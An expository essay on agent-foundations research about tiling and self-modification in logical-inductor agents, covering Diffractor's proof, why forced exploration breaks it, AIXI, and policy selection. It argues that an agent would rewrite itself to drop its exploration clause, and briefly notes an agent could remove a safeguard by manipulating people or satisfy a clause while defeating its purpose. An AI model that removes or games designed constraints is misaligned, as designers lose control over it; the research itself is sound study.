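Diffractor compares the difficulty to swimming to a distant island that keeps moving further away. A swimmer may stay on the shore despite being sure that anyone who kept swimming would reach the island, because at every stage there is a small chance of giving up and drowning for some unforeseen reason. Suppose the island is worth 1, the shore 0.5 and drowning 0. If the swimmer expects to give up with probability 0.01 at each stage, the swim is worthwhile when the island is 68 stages away but not when it is 69.

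More practice doesn't necessarily help if the island gets farther away as fast as the swimmer's doubt shrinks. Suppose that on day n the island is n stages away and the chance of giving up at each stage is 1/n. The swimmer's doubt about any single stage falls to zero, as a limit theorem would guarantee, but the chance of arriving is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which never rises above 37 percent, so the swimmer stays on the shore every day. The swimmer would do better to hand control to a program that can only swim, which is the kind of replacement a tiling theorem should rule out.

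Forgetting also shortens the horizon. Suppose that, instead of giving traders the full list of past actions, we let the agent remember only the last week exactly and describe everything earlier as "what I would have done". If this agent considers letting a rival choose for ten days, the rival's first days will have dropped out of the exact record by the end, and the later self will assume that it chose those actions itself. Its estimate will then be about a different history, so the agent can't use it today to evaluate the ten-day plan. Self-trust then lasts only about as long as the agent's exact memory, however large c is.

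## A tiling theorem that exploration breaks

The restricted theorem compares sequences of actions, but an agent may be satisfied with its actions and still want to change its code. Demski (2018), in *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)*, gives counterfactual mugging as an example. The problem satisfies all of the restricted theorem's assumptions, yet an agent facing it would want to make itself updateless. The predictor's prize depends on what the agent would have done if the calculation had come out differently, and comparing actions within one history leaves that out.

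*Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, Diffractor's second post on the subject, makes the choice of a successor part of every decision. It tries to prove that an agent maximising expected utility will always choose successors that do the same. One line of the proof is false if the agent explores, as Diffractor points out midway through.

### Choosing an action and a successor together

Each day the agent's program outputs an action and the program that will run the next day. That next program does the same, so choosing a successor starts a chain of later programs. An agent that never rewrites itself outputs its own program every day.

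As before, let h be the list of past actions. For a possible action x and a candidate successor B, U(h, x, B) is the utility of the complete sequence: h, then x today, then everything that B and its own successors do. On day n, the agent considers every pair of an action and a candidate from a finite list and picks the pair with the highest value of

Eₙ(U(h, x, B) | Aₙ = x).

If its own rule ties with another candidate, it keeps its own rule.

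The agent conditions on its action but not on its choice of successor. With two actions and 1,000 candidate successors, there are 2,000 pairs. If the agent spread its probability evenly over them, conditioning on a pair would mean dividing by 0.0005, compared with 0.5 for the action alone. The agent can leave the successor out because the utility function is assumed to depend only on actions. If the environment also reacted to the agent's code, these estimates would not account for that.

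Diffractor limits the list to programs that are sure to finish in a reasonable time, though more can be added later. A commenter replied that every program on such a list might be far from optimal. So the theorem is about whether the agent would rather be another program on the list, not whether it does well.

### Four assumptions

The proof rests on four assumptions, which I will call agreement, fairness, copying and conditional self-trust.

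Agreement connects "whatever I do" with a particular action. Let A stand for whatever the agent's own program does from today on, and A′ for whatever it does from tomorrow on. If a is the action that the agent will in fact take today, agreement requires

Eₙ U(h, A) = Eₙ(U(h, a, A′) | Aₙ = a).

For example, an agent that is about to go left and expects 0.7 from going left must also expect 0.7 from "whatever I do". The restricted theorem makes a similar assumption, and Diffractor again thinks logical inductors probably satisfy it.

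The test case is matching pennies against a player who can predict the agent. An agent that reasons causally ends up expecting 0.5 from heads, 0.5 from tails and 0 from playing, so its estimates disagree. Demski adds the option of not playing, which pays 0.25. The causal agent prefers the illusory 0.5 and gets 0 every time. An agent that conditions on its own action expects 0 from heads and from tails, so it declines and collects 25 over a hundred rounds. (Demski's text has the evidential agent chasing the 0.5, but his argument only makes sense for the causal one.)

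Researchers disagree about what the causal agent's failure means. Demski reports that the discoverer of the restricted theorem tends to call such games unfair, because no choice does well in them. Demski blames the agent's estimates. If the other player sees every move before replying, both moves are worth 0, and experience could correct an agent that expects 0.5. He proposes that a learning agent should have no beliefs about the results of its actions that it could systematically correct in this way. He therefore treats agreement as a requirement on the agent's design, whereas on the first view it limits the environments that the theorem covers.

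Demski's view fits a player who sees the actual move, since every successor would then get 0 and the agent would gain nothing by rewriting itself. It doesn't fit the version in which the environment contains a fixed copy of the old program, because there a rewrite does pay, however good the agent's estimates are. Fairness excludes this case. For every candidate B, let b be the action B would take today and B′ the successor it would install. Fairness requires

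Eₙ U(h, b, B′) = Eₙ(U(h, b, B′) | Aₙ = b).

The left side is the estimated value of a sequence of actions, and the right side is that estimate once the agent learns that it is itself taking the first action. Fairness means that learning this neither raises nor lowers the estimate. The commenter who had thought the assumption unnecessary accepted a more exact form of it, in which uncertainty about the utility of a given sequence must not be correlated with claims about what certain programs will do.

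Newcomb's problem fails this test. Suppose a one-boxing agent faces a perfect predictor, with 10 in the opaque box and 1 in the other. Feeding "take both" into the utility function gives 11, because the prediction stays the same. Conditional on the agent taking both, the opaque box is empty and the value is 1. Diffractor also leaves open what the agent would do in Parfit's hitchhiker, where a driver rescues a stranded traveller only if he predicts that the traveller will pay him afterwards. In both problems, an earlier event depends on a prediction of a later action.

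Copying, which Diffractor calls strategy stealing, requires the agent to have worked out each rival's move and added the rival's own successor to its list by the next day. The test case is an environment that rewards the hamster dance. The agent thinks it remembers the steps but isn't certain, while another program knows them all. If a correct step is worth 1 and the agent is 80 percent sure that the next step is to move its arm left, it expects 0.8 from moving its arm left and 1 from whatever the dance program does. It therefore has good reason to hand control to that program, even though the environment is fair. If it first runs the dance program and sees that the next step is to the left, both estimates become 1, and the agent can copy the step and keep its own decision rule.

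The agent copies one step at a time, so it doesn't need to know a rival's whole plan in advance, which the restricted theorem required. A rival may even react to its surroundings, as long as the agent can run it at each step. But the agent has to run every rival on its list, so it needs more computing power than any of them, and the theorem still doesn't cover a rival as capable as the agent.

Conditional self-trust adds a condition to the ordinary self-trust of logical inductors. For a quantity X and a sentence φ, it requires

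Eₙ₋₁(Eₙ(X) | φ) = Eₙ₋₁(X | φ).

Diffractor calls this "emphatically false in general", as a coin toss shows. Let φ be "the coin landed heads", and let X be 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Given φ, the agent's present estimate of X is 1. But if the agent won't see the coin until next week, its estimate tomorrow will be 0.5 even if the coin landed heads, so the two sides differ. If the agent sees the coin by tomorrow, both sides are 1. Diffractor therefore assumes conditional self-trust only for sentences whose truth the agent will know by the next day. The proof needs it only for sentences about the action the agent took the day before.

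### The proof

The proof is by contradiction. It assumes that on day n − 1 the agent is considering an action x and some rival B looks strictly better as a successor than the agent's own rule.

1. Suppose the agent takes x on day n − 1. From here on, h includes x.
2. If the agent has kept its own rule, then on day n it picks the pair with the highest estimate. Call its action a. By copying, the rival's action b and the rival's successor B′ also form a pair that the agent could have picked. Therefore Eₙ(U(h, a, A′) | Aₙ = a) ≥ Eₙ(U(h, b, B′) | Aₙ = b).
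3. By agreement, the left side equals Eₙ U(h, A), the estimate for the agent's own course.
4. By fairness, the right side equals Eₙ U(h, b, B′). The agent has run B and knows that its action is b, so this is also Eₙ U(h, B), the estimate for the rival's course.
5. So if the agent takes x on day n − 1, it will rate its own course on day n at least as highly as the rival's. The agent can go through this reasoning on day n − 1, so it has a proof of this "if" sentence.
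6. Given that it takes x, the agent therefore expects its later estimate for its own course to be at least as high as its later estimate for the rival's.
7. By conditional self-trust, the same is true of its present estimates. The rival does not look better after all.

Since ties go to the agent's own rule, the agent keeps it. If the assumptions hold every day, a maximiser keeps choosing maximisers forever. The agent only needs to know that, by its estimates on day n, its choice that day will be at least as good as copying the rival, and it can know this without knowing what the choice will be.

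The step from the proof to the expectation relies on a fifth assumption, that whenever the agent has proved "if φ, then X is at least c", its estimate of X given φ is at least c. A logical inductor can violate this when φ is unlikely, as it does in Garrabrant's 5-and-10 problem. Eisenstat's stricter inductor satisfies it for any φ of positive probability, but the same requirement also stops an agent from crossing the troll's bridge.

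### The inequality that exploration makes false

The inequality in step 2 holds because the agent picks the pair with the highest estimate. An exploring agent sometimes does something else, and Diffractor points this out in a "very important note" in the proof.

Suppose that only day n matters, that one action is worth 1 and the other 0.5, and that all the agent's estimates are correct. The rival always takes the better action. The agent also prefers it, but its exploration clause makes it take the worse one on one day in ten. On the other nine days, both sides of the inequality are 1. On the exploration day, the left side is 0.5 and the right is 1, so the inequality is false.

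On day n − 1, the agent cannot tell which kind of day comes next. It expects 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95 from its own course and 1 from the rival's. It can't prove that its own course will look at least as good as the rival's, because on some days its own course will look worse.

Exploring less often narrows the gap but does not close it. If the agent explores one day in a thousand, the estimates are 0.9995 and 1, and a rule that picks the highest estimate makes the same choice as it would if the gap were 0.5. Better information would not help either, since the agent in the example has no false beliefs. Diffractor suspects a connection with AIXI, which is optimal by its own starting beliefs but no longer is once it explores.

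Diffractor's note concerns only the inequality, but agreement can also fail with the same numbers. The estimate for "whatever I do" is 0.95, while the estimate for the action the agent actually takes is 1 on ordinary days and 0.5 on exploration days, so the two never match. Traders cannot close the gap. Suppose one buys "whatever I do" for 0.95 and sells a conditional contract on the better action at 1. It gains 0.05 on each of the nine ordinary days but loses the whole 0.45 on the exploration day, when the conditional contract is void and the purchase pays only 0.5.

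Agreement fails here only because the inductor cannot predict when the agent will explore. If it could, it would value "whatever I do" at 0.5 before an exploration day and at 1 before an ordinary one, and agreement would always hold. The proof would still fail, because the inequality would still be false on exploration days.

Demski describes two ways agreement can come about, and forced exploration interferes with both. In the first, the agent learns to predict its own action, so its estimate for "whatever I do" is already its estimate for that action. Exploration keeps the agent from making that prediction. In the second, the agent's beliefs about what each action would cause equal its conditional estimates. Every action it thinks it might take must then look about equally good, because otherwise the agent could predict which one its rule would pick. But exploration gives a positive probability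 to actions that look clearly worse. Demski also mentions a more exotic possibility, that the differences between the two sets of estimates might cancel out.

Some problems prevent self-prediction even without exploration. In Demski's example, someone offers the agent 100 dollars minus the degree to which it expected its own action. If the degree is a percentage, an agent certain of its action would get nothing, while any other action would have paid 100 dollars. Demski concludes that designers can't require an agent to always know what it will do, but they can make its beliefs about the effects of its actions match its conditional estimates.

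An exploring agent satisfies a weaker form of agreement, in which the estimate for "whatever I do" equals the average of the estimates for the separate actions, weighted by their probabilities. That average is the 0.95 in the example. With this weaker form, the proof would show only that the agent's own course is at most 0.05 worse than the rival's, which isn't enough to make the agent keep its own course.

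### Why the proof also needs exploration

Without the exploration clause, the inequality follows from the definition of the agent's rule, provided both sides are meaningful. The right side is an estimate conditional on the agent taking the rival's action b. If the agent is sure to prefer another action, that estimate is unreliable or undefined unless the agent explores. The proof therefore requires the agent both to explore and not to explore, which Diffractor calls a "weird tension".

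Without exploration, Diffractor expects the conditional estimates to become increasingly nonsensical and to allow self-fulfilling beliefs, as in the cosmic-ray example.

The trouble also affects fairness. The post presents fairness as a condition on the environment, but the formula also constrains the agent's beliefs. Suppose that Garrabrant's wealthy trader keeps the estimate for the ten-dollar bill, conditional on the agent taking it, at 0.01. The utility function returns 1 on the input "take the ten", and the inductor eventually learns this, as it would for any program. Fairness would then require 0.01 to equal 1. Fairness therefore fails even though the environment pays every program the same for the same bill and contains no predictor. Assuming fairness thus also means assuming that the agent has no spurious beliefs about the actions its rivals would take.

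Such an agent would not tile, because it would replace its own rule with a better one. Suppose again that only day n matters. On day n the agent takes the five, because it rates the ten at 0.01. On day n − 1 it chooses a successor for day n, and its estimates are conditional only on what it does on day n − 1. It therefore rates a program that always takes the ten at 1 and keeping its own rule at 0.5, so it installs the other program. The false belief about the ten determines its action on day n but does not distort its estimates on day n − 1.

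Demski notes that his arguments apply only to actions the agent keeps taking as it learns, because nobody can profit from a bet whose condition never comes true. He doubts that odd beliefs about other actions will be a big obstacle to tiling results, since the conditions he considered concern actions the agent takes. That is true of the agreement condition, but the fairness condition also covers every action a rival would take, including those the agent always avoids.

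A falling exploration rate shrinks the shortfall but doesn't repair the proof. If the agent in the example explored at rate 1/n, it would expect to fall short by only 0.0005 on day 1,000. But the proof relies on exact equalities, and logical inductors satisfy the corresponding properties only in the limit, with or without exploration. Diffractor sees some promise here because the proof looks only one day ahead, so errors might not build up as they do for the swimmer and the receding island.

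Small errors also undo the rule for ties. In the exact version, a rival that would behave just like the agent gets the same estimate, so the agent keeps its own rule. An error as small as 0.001 may make the rival look slightly better, and the agent then installs it for no good reason. Demski called the theorem "very preliminary", and Demski and colleagues present their 2025 results for expected-utility maximisers as a sketch.

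Even an exact theorem would not show that the agent acts well. Diffractor is unsure how the agent would handle the procrastination paradox, in which pressing a button is better the later it happens, but never pressing it has utility 0. For example, pressing on day n might have utility 1 − 1/n. Waiting one more day then always looks slightly better to an agent that trusts its successor to press, so it could keep its rule forever and never press.

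### Objections to conditional self-trust

In the comments on *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, one reader objected to conditional self-trust because of undecidable sentences, which the axioms neither prove nor refute. A logical inductor doesn't give probability 1 to a true undecidable sentence even in the limit, so the agent never becomes certain that the condition holds. In terms of the earlier example, nobody ever looks at the coin. The commenter suggested putting the condition inside the later estimate:

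Eₙ₋₁(Eₙ(X | φ)) = Eₙ₋₁(X | φ).

This holds even for a coin that nobody sees, because tomorrow's estimate of X given heads will still be 1.

Diffractor replied that the assumption was never meant to cover all sentences. The only φ in the proof is a claim about which action the agent took, which the agent's own program settles. The suggested replacement would not work in the proof, because the agent supposes that φ is true and then derives a fact about its *unconditional* estimates on the next day. It needs to know what those estimates will be if φ holds, so the condition has to stay outside them. The commenter then pointed out that φ must be resolved by day n, not just eventually, and Diffractor agreed.

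The self-trust theorem for logical inductors gives this restricted version some support. The theorem allows a weight that varies continuously with the prices up to day n, and the price of φ on day n is itself such a weight. If that price is 1 whenever φ is true and 0 whenever it is false, weighting by the price amounts to counting only the cases in which φ is true:

Eₙ₋₁(X · 1(φ)) ≈ Eₙ₋₁(Eₙ(X) · 1(φ)).

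Dividing both sides by the probability of φ gives conditional self-trust, with some error. The sharp cutoff in the agent's rule causes no problem here, because the weight depends on the probability assigned to a choice the agent has already made.

In the post, Diffractor found the restricted version extremely plausible but did not know whether logical inductors achieve it in the limit. In the comments, Diffractor was less confident that conditional self-trust holds for all conditions and promised to work out where it goes wrong, but did not do so in that discussion.

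The argument could fail at several points, one of which is the division, because dividing by the probability of an unlikely action magnifies errors. The agent needs conditional self-trust for every action it considers on day n − 1, including those it is almost sure not to take. A pure maximiser has no guarantee of this for unlikely actions, and if an agent explores often enough to get the guarantee, the inequality in step 2 no longer holds.

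## Would an agent that explores choose a successor that explores?

Exploration breaks one inequality in Diffractor's tiling proof, which leaves open whether an exploring agent would keep its own rule for some other reason. There is a short, direct argument that it would not. Suppose the agent compares two successors, one identical to itself and one identical except that it lacks the exploration clause. The argument has four premises.

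1. The agent ranks successors by its present estimates of what they will earn.
2. Those estimates are accurate.
3. Utility depends only on the actions a successor takes, not on the code that picks them.
4. The successor without the clause will go on having accurate estimates.

If all four hold, the successor without the clause takes the best action every round, and the one with the clause takes a worse action on a fraction ε of rounds, so the agent expects to gain ε times the payoff gap each round by dropping the clause. With ε at one percent and a gap of 0.5, that is 0.005 a round, or 5 over a thousand rounds. The rewrite carries no penalty, so any positive gain is enough reason to drop the clause.

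*Musings on exploration* reaches the same conclusion by considering irreversible actions, which make the gap enormous. It predicts that any agent with an exploration step would "self-modify it away as it grew ...".

### A theorem about self-modification

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) contains a formal counterpart to this argument. In its model, every action combines something the agent does in the world with a choice of the policy that will select its next action. At any step, the agent can install any policy that has a name, and it knows what each one would do. The paper acknowledges that this overstates what a real agent could do.

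The agent's choice of successor depends on how it values the future. A "hedonistic" agent judges later events by the utility function it will have then, so it does best by installing a utility function that gives everything the top score. An "ignorant" agent assumes that its present policy will keep choosing its actions whatever it installs, so it is indifferent between rewrites and may damage itself by accident. A "realistic" agent judges the future by its present utility function and accounts for the new policy choosing its later actions.

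Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later installs also acts optimally in the situations the agent reaches. Suppose a candidate successor would take an inferior action after some observation. The agent gives every observation a positive probability, so this candidate has a strictly lower expected value than a policy that always acts optimally, and an optimal policy wouldn't install it.

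An exploring successor is a candidate of this kind, because on some rounds it takes an action that the agent rates lower. The paper lists as a problem that realistic agents may turn themselves into agents that don't explore, since forced exploration usually lowers expected utility. The theorem doesn't strictly cover an agent that starts with an exploration clause, because its first policy is not optimal. But the same reasoning applies from the first round on which the agent follows its estimates in choosing both its action and its successor.

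The theorem includes the third premise, because it assumes that neither the agent's beliefs nor its utility function depends on modifications. It doesn't need the second or fourth. "Optimal" here means optimal by the agent's own beliefs, whether or not they are accurate. So the theorem supports the claim that the agent would drop exploration, but not the claim that it would be better off.

### AIXI with and without exploration

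The same distinction explains the remark that AIXI is optimal by its own starting beliefs but AIXI with exploration is not. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is an agent that no computer could run exactly. It weights every program that could be producing its observations and rewards by simplicity, giving a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ), so a program ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much. It discards programs that its observations contradict, then takes the action with the highest expected total reward under the remaining weights, assuming that it will choose its later actions the same way.

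By these weights, AIXI's policy is worth more than the same policy with exploration steps added. Changing a maximiser's actions can't raise the quantity it maximises. Demski and Garrabrant call AIXI's optimality in this sense "fairly trivial", since it is essentially the definition of AIXI. If AIXI with exploration could choose a successor by AIXI's weights, it would choose plain AIXI.

Long-run results favour exploration. Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI eventually stops exploring. He also proved that no agent of its kind, with fixed starting beliefs, can approach the best possible performance in every computable environment, even on average over time. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) notes that AIXI is guaranteed to learn to predict rewards only for the course of action it follows. However, a modified AIXI that randomises by Thompson sampling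 has a long-run performance guarantee in every environment that a program with access to random numbers could produce.

The two kinds of result are compatible because one concerns performance in every environment and the other concerns expected reward under the agent's own weights. Suppose AIXI has 100 rounds left and a lever that always gives a reward of 0.5. Its weights give a second lever a 99.9 percent chance of always giving 0 and a 0.1 percent chance of always giving 1. Trying the second lever once loses about 0.5 in expectation and brings an expected later gain of about 0.05, so AIXI never tries it. If the second lever does give 1, AIXI misses out on 50, and an exploring agent would probably have found out. That loss counts in full in a guarantee for every environment, but AIXI weights it by a thousandth. An agent choosing a successor uses its present weights, so a successor's long-run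 guarantee counts in its favour only if the agent already expects to benefit from it.

### How accurate estimates can go bad

The fourth premise is the weakest. Exploration made the agent's estimates accurate, and the argument assumes that they will stay accurate after exploration stops.

In the 5-and-10 problem, an agent that has learned to take the ten might still return to the spurious belief that the five is better. It sees every day that taking the ten gives a reward of 1, but a logical inductor's prices can be badly wrong on any single day, and one day the estimate for the ten might fall below the estimate for the five. If some trader has by then grown rich on unrelated bets, it can keep the price of the ten low from then on, as in Garrabrant's example. Nobody has shown that ordinary inductors behave this way.

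A correct belief can also become spurious when the world changes. If the agent correctly believes that an action has a payoff of 0.4 and never takes it again, it won't notice if the payoff rises to 1.

An agent that foresaw such errors would have a reason to guard against them, but self-trust makes them hard to foresee. If the agent now values the ten at 1, it expects its later estimate to be 1 on average. It may still think it might later value the ten at 0.01. By the weighted version of the self-trust theorem, its present estimate of the ten's value in those cases is also about 0.01. It therefore treats the low estimate as something it will have learned, not as a mistake.

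The theorem applies to estimates of definite quantities, not to the basic rule's conditional estimates, which can be wrong when an action is unlikely. An agent can therefore sometimes foresee its own spurious belief, as did the agent that expected to take the five the next day and installed a program that always takes the ten. But that program doesn't explore either. If an agent knows which action is best and expects this to stay true, a successor that always takes that action protects it fully, while one that explores loses ε times the payoff gap every round. In a stable world, an agent that foresees the error has no reason to keep exploring, and it may have a reason to drop its decision rule.

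### Exploration in a stable world and a changing one

Exploration is worth the lost reward when the agent expects to lack useful information later. Suppose that in each of 1,000 rounds, action A gives a reward of 0.5 and action B gives 0.4. If the agent knows that these rewards will not change, a one percent exploration clause makes it take B about ten times, which loses about 1 in total and teaches it nothing, so it is right to remove the clause.

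Now suppose that B has a 10 percent chance of rising to 1 and staying there, and that the rise is equally likely to come on any round from 401 to 600. Payoffs aren't random otherwise, so taking B once shows whether it has risen. The agent could never test B, or keep the one percent clause, or plan its tests. A reasonable plan is to try B every 25 rounds from round 425 to round 600, and to switch to B for good if it pays 1. The expected totals are approximately:

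| Successor | B stays at 0.4 | B rises to 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never tests B | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| One percent clause | 499 | 698 | 519 |
| Planned tests | 499 | 744 | 524 |

With the clause, the agent needs about 100 rounds on average to discover the rise, and then gains an extra 0.5 in most of the remaining 400 or so. The probability of this gain, nearly 200 in total, is 0.1, and in the other cases the agent loses 1 by having the clause. The clause raises the agent's expected total whenever the chance of a rise is more than about half a percent.

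Self-trust doesn't stop the agent from seeing this. Suppose it reaches round 601 without having tested B. Its estimate for B is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.46, so it would take A. If it tests B, its next estimate will be either 0.4 or 1, which still averages 0.46, as self-trust requires. But it expects to choose better afterwards, earning 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55 a round instead of 0.5. Testing B loses 0.04 on average in that round and gains 0.05 in each of the 399 that follow, about 20 in all. This expected improvement in later choices is called the value of information.

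The calculation depends on the agent's own probability that B will rise. If the agent is wrongly certain that B will stay at 0.4, it expects to gain 1 by removing the clause. An observer who knows that the chance of a rise is 10 percent would expect the agent to lose about 19.

### No feedback on a rewrite

The agent can't easily learn from experience whether removing the clause was a mistake. If it never tests B, it gets 0.5 every round, as it expected, whether or not B's payoff has risen.

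A trial run would mislead it too. If it switches the clause off for the first 100 rounds, it earns 50 instead of about 49.9. This looks like a small success in both worlds, because B can't rise before round 401. Demski and colleagues argue that, in general, an agent cannot learn how good a permanent change to itself is, because at any finite time it has not observed all of the consequences. They expect that even the most realistic tiling theorems will have to limit the self-modifications they cover, especially for agents that learn.

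Forced exploration can't fill this gap by trying out rewrites at random. Suppose the clause also covers the choice of successor, so that on one percent of rounds the agent installs a random program from its list, and one program in ten has no exploration clause. The agent then has a 0.1 percent chance of losing the clause each round, and about a 63 percent chance of losing it within 1,000 rounds. A successor without the clause chooses by its estimates alone and may never put it back. Other rewrites would be worse. *Musings on exploration* lists overwriting one's source code with random bits, along with launching a nuclear arsenal, among the actions not to explore.

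### Exploring by choice and exploring by force

In the changing world, the best successor in the table has no exploration clause, yet it tests B up to eight times. When it tries B on round 425, it does so because B has the highest expected value once later rounds are counted. A maximiser can prefer such a successor without conflict. A clause that forces exploration conflicts with maximising because it sometimes makes the agent take an action it rates lower even after counting what it would learn. An agent that removes the clause may therefore go on exploring.

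The basic rule for logical inductors can't produce this kind of exploration, because it considers only the current round's utility, and on round 425 B has lower expected utility than A. For this reason, *musings on exploration* proposes giving these agents a single utility summed over all rounds, as AIXI has.

Planning the best tests can also take a lot of computation. A commenter on the post says this is why practical learning algorithms use simpler methods, such as Thompson sampling. For a limited set of simple environments, Thompson sampling can run in polynomial time, while the commenter believes, but isn't certain, that computing the ideal plan cannot. A bounded agent that can't compute the plan worth 524 could then have a reason to keep the crude clause worth 519, since that is still better than never testing B.

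Chosen exploration also needs self-trust, because information is useful only if the later self uses it well. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) studies a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions as well as its observations. It plans only one step ahead and relies on its predictions of what it will do after that. Wyeth's example "Sink or swim", which he credits to Diffractor, has the same payoffs as the case of the swimmer and the receding island, but this island stays put. An excellent swimmer that gives itself less than an even chance of choosing to swim once in the water stays on land and never finds out that it would have swum. An agent that planned its whole future in advance would jump in, but it couldn't allow for anything that might change its later actions, such as radiation flipping bits in a robot's memory.

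Wyeth tried to prove that such an agent acts almost optimally if its predictions come close enough to the true environment combined with its own policy. He has since marked the theorem as broken, because the agent may underestimate the value of actions it doesn't take, and he doubts that the theorem is true as stated. So even strong self-trust may not remove false beliefs about untaken actions. Valuing information doesn't correct a belief that the agent holds with certainty, because an agent that is sure the ten yields 0.01 expects to learn nothing by taking it.

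Another commenter on *musings on exploration* isn't convinced that an agent would remove forced exploration. If the exploration clause is useful and the agent can recognise this, the agent has a reason to keep it. The clearest example is the chicken rule, which never fires if the agent's logic is consistent. Removing it therefore gains nothing, and the agent can see that it would lose its ability to reason about the actions it doesn't take. The commenter compares the choice to Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, because what the agent would do if it found a proof of its own action affects how well it can reason when it finds none.

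The commenter thinks the same points seem to apply to real exploration, but expects that a better understanding may separate the two cases. Real exploration actually happens, so the agent must weigh its downsides against its benefits. Löb's theorem shapes most of what researchers know about tiling for proof-based agents, but it fails if one replaces "provable" with "has probability at least 0.95". Tiling for exploring agents could therefore look very different.

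### Allowing only successors that explore

Designers could instead let the agent choose only among successors that have an exploration clause. Demski and colleagues define trust relative to a set of possible modifications. One stage of an agent trusts a later stage if it would not prefer any modification in the set. If every program in the set explores on at least one percent of rounds, an agent with a one percent clause is at no disadvantage for exploring. In the stable world, its own rule and the best alternative both earn 499, so it keeps its own rule if ties go to that rule.

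This alone doesn't repair Diffractor's proof, which compares the two courses one day at a time. If the rival explores on different days, it still looks better than the agent on the days the agent explores, even though the two are equal on average. The inequality holds every day only if all the programs explore on the same days and take the same forced actions.

Designers could also leave every successor available and make the utility function penalise removing the clause. A drawback, according to Everitt and colleagues, is that some self-modifications are useful, such as one that makes the program faster and leaves its behaviour nearly unchanged, and it may be hard to write a utility function that permits only those.

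Neither approach covers every way of avoiding exploration. Demski and colleagues point out that a system might remove a safeguard by manipulating people as well as by editing its own code. If the clause sets only a minimum frequency, an agent can also obey it but defeat its purpose by choosing when to explore. In the changing world, a minimum of one percent over 1,000 rounds requires ten tests of B. The agent could make all ten in the first ten rounds, nearly 400 rounds before B could rise.

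## Other sources of reliable beliefs about untaken actions

Forced exploration shows an agent what happens when it takes an action that nobody expects, and an agent with accurate estimates has a reason to remove the exploration clause. Researchers have proposed other ways to form reliable beliefs about untaken actions. Each can be judged by whether it supplies evidence about those actions, whether a predictor can foresee what the agent will do, and whether the agent would want to keep using it.

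### Exploring where a predictor can see it

In Garrabrant's problem with a predictor, the predictor couldn't foresee exploration, so the agent never saw how much it would earn by reliably taking the five. The agent could instead explore on a predictable schedule, such as every hundredth round. In *Predictable Exploration*, Demski gives two reasons why this isn't enough.

A predictable exploration schedule has two problems. First, the agent's own inductor can learn the schedule too. If the agent explores once every 100 rounds, the inductor assigns almost no probability to exploration on the other 99, so its estimate for an avoided action becomes unreliable again. Second, opponents can exploit a predictable action. In the prisoner's dilemma, an opponent that knows the agent will cooperate can defect and get 3, leaving the agent with 0. The agent then learns to defect.

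Demski handles opponents by having the agent explore over policies instead of actions. A policy is a rule for turning what the agent knows into an action. For example, his NicerBot policy cooperates with a probability slightly higher than its estimate of the other player's probability of cooperating. If the margin is 0.05 and NicerBot predicts accurately, an opponent that always defects averages 1.10 with the payoffs used earlier, because NicerBot still cooperates one time in twenty. An opponent that always cooperates gets 2. If opponents can see when the agent is about to play NicerBot, they have a reason to cooperate on those rounds, and the agent learns that the policy works well.

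Not every opponent would cooperate. LIEDT and LICDT defect against NicerBot, and a shrewd opponent might defect to teach the agent a more generous policy. Even an opponent that maximises its payoff does best by cooperating only 95 percent of the time, for a payoff of 2.05.

### Choosing a policy early and acting on it late

The agent can keep its own inductor from predicting when it will explore by basing exploration on an earlier version of the inductor. On day 1,000,000, for example, it might use the prices from day 1,000 to decide whether to explore. The day-1,000 prices can't predict this decision because it depends on them. A predictor that has run the inductor for much longer can repeat the calculation and identify the exploration rounds.

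If the agent also acted on the day-1,000 prices, it would be easier to predict but less intelligent. Demski therefore splits the decision into two stages. The agent uses the early prices to choose a policy, and the policy then uses the day-1,000,000 prices to choose the action. In the version he develops in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, the agent on day n runs the inductor up to an earlier day f(n) and estimates the utility of each policy on a list. It usually picks the policy with the highest estimate and occasionally explores another.

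In Garrabrant's problem, suppose the list contains the policies "always take the five" and "always take the ten", and the predictor uses the prices of day n. If f(n) is early enough for those prices to reflect the choice of policy, the agent earns 0.105 whenever it picks the first policy and 0.010 whenever it picks the second, so it learns to take the five. If it still explores by taking the ten on one percent of rounds, its average falls to about 0.104.

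Policy selection also solves the ordinary 5-and-10 problem. One policy on the list might be the basic rule, which takes the action with the highest estimate at the late prices. Suppose a wealthy trader has corrupted those prices so that the basic rule takes the five and earns 0.5. The early stage compares policies by their results, so it ranks "always take the ten", which earns 1, above the basic rule, even if the late prices imply that the ten is worth less than the five.

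The list of policies has to grow, or the agent might never consider the best one. If it grows too fast, most policies on it will have poor estimates at any given time, even though each estimate eventually becomes accurate. An agent that chooses the policy with the highest estimate will then tend to choose one that the inductor has overrated. Demski argues that growing the list slowly enough avoids this, because a trader could profit by betting against the top-rated policies if they were all overrated, but he doesn't work out how slow the growth must be.

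### Predictability against intelligence

The proposal doesn't specify how early the first stage should be. By then the agent should know enough to choose a policy sensibly, but not yet know the facts it would do better to ignore. Counterfactual mugging shows how these requirements can conflict. Before the agent knows the result of the calculation, paying the predictor has the higher expected value, so it picks a policy of paying. If the calculation is easy enough to finish in the first stage, the agent picks a policy of refusing. A slower-growing f leaves more calculations unfinished at that stage, but it also makes the agent's other beliefs cruder.

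The delay depends heavily on f. Suppose the inductor needs 1,000 days to learn which policy is best. If f(n) is the square root of n, the agent acts on that knowledge from day 1,000,000. If f(n) is the base-2 logarithm of n, it does so only from day 2¹⁰⁰⁰, a number with 302 digits. Demski calls policy selection "just a dirty trick" because it gives no guidance on choosing f. He also considers adding stages in which an even earlier version of the inductor decides how to choose the policy, but someone would still have to decide which stage comes first.

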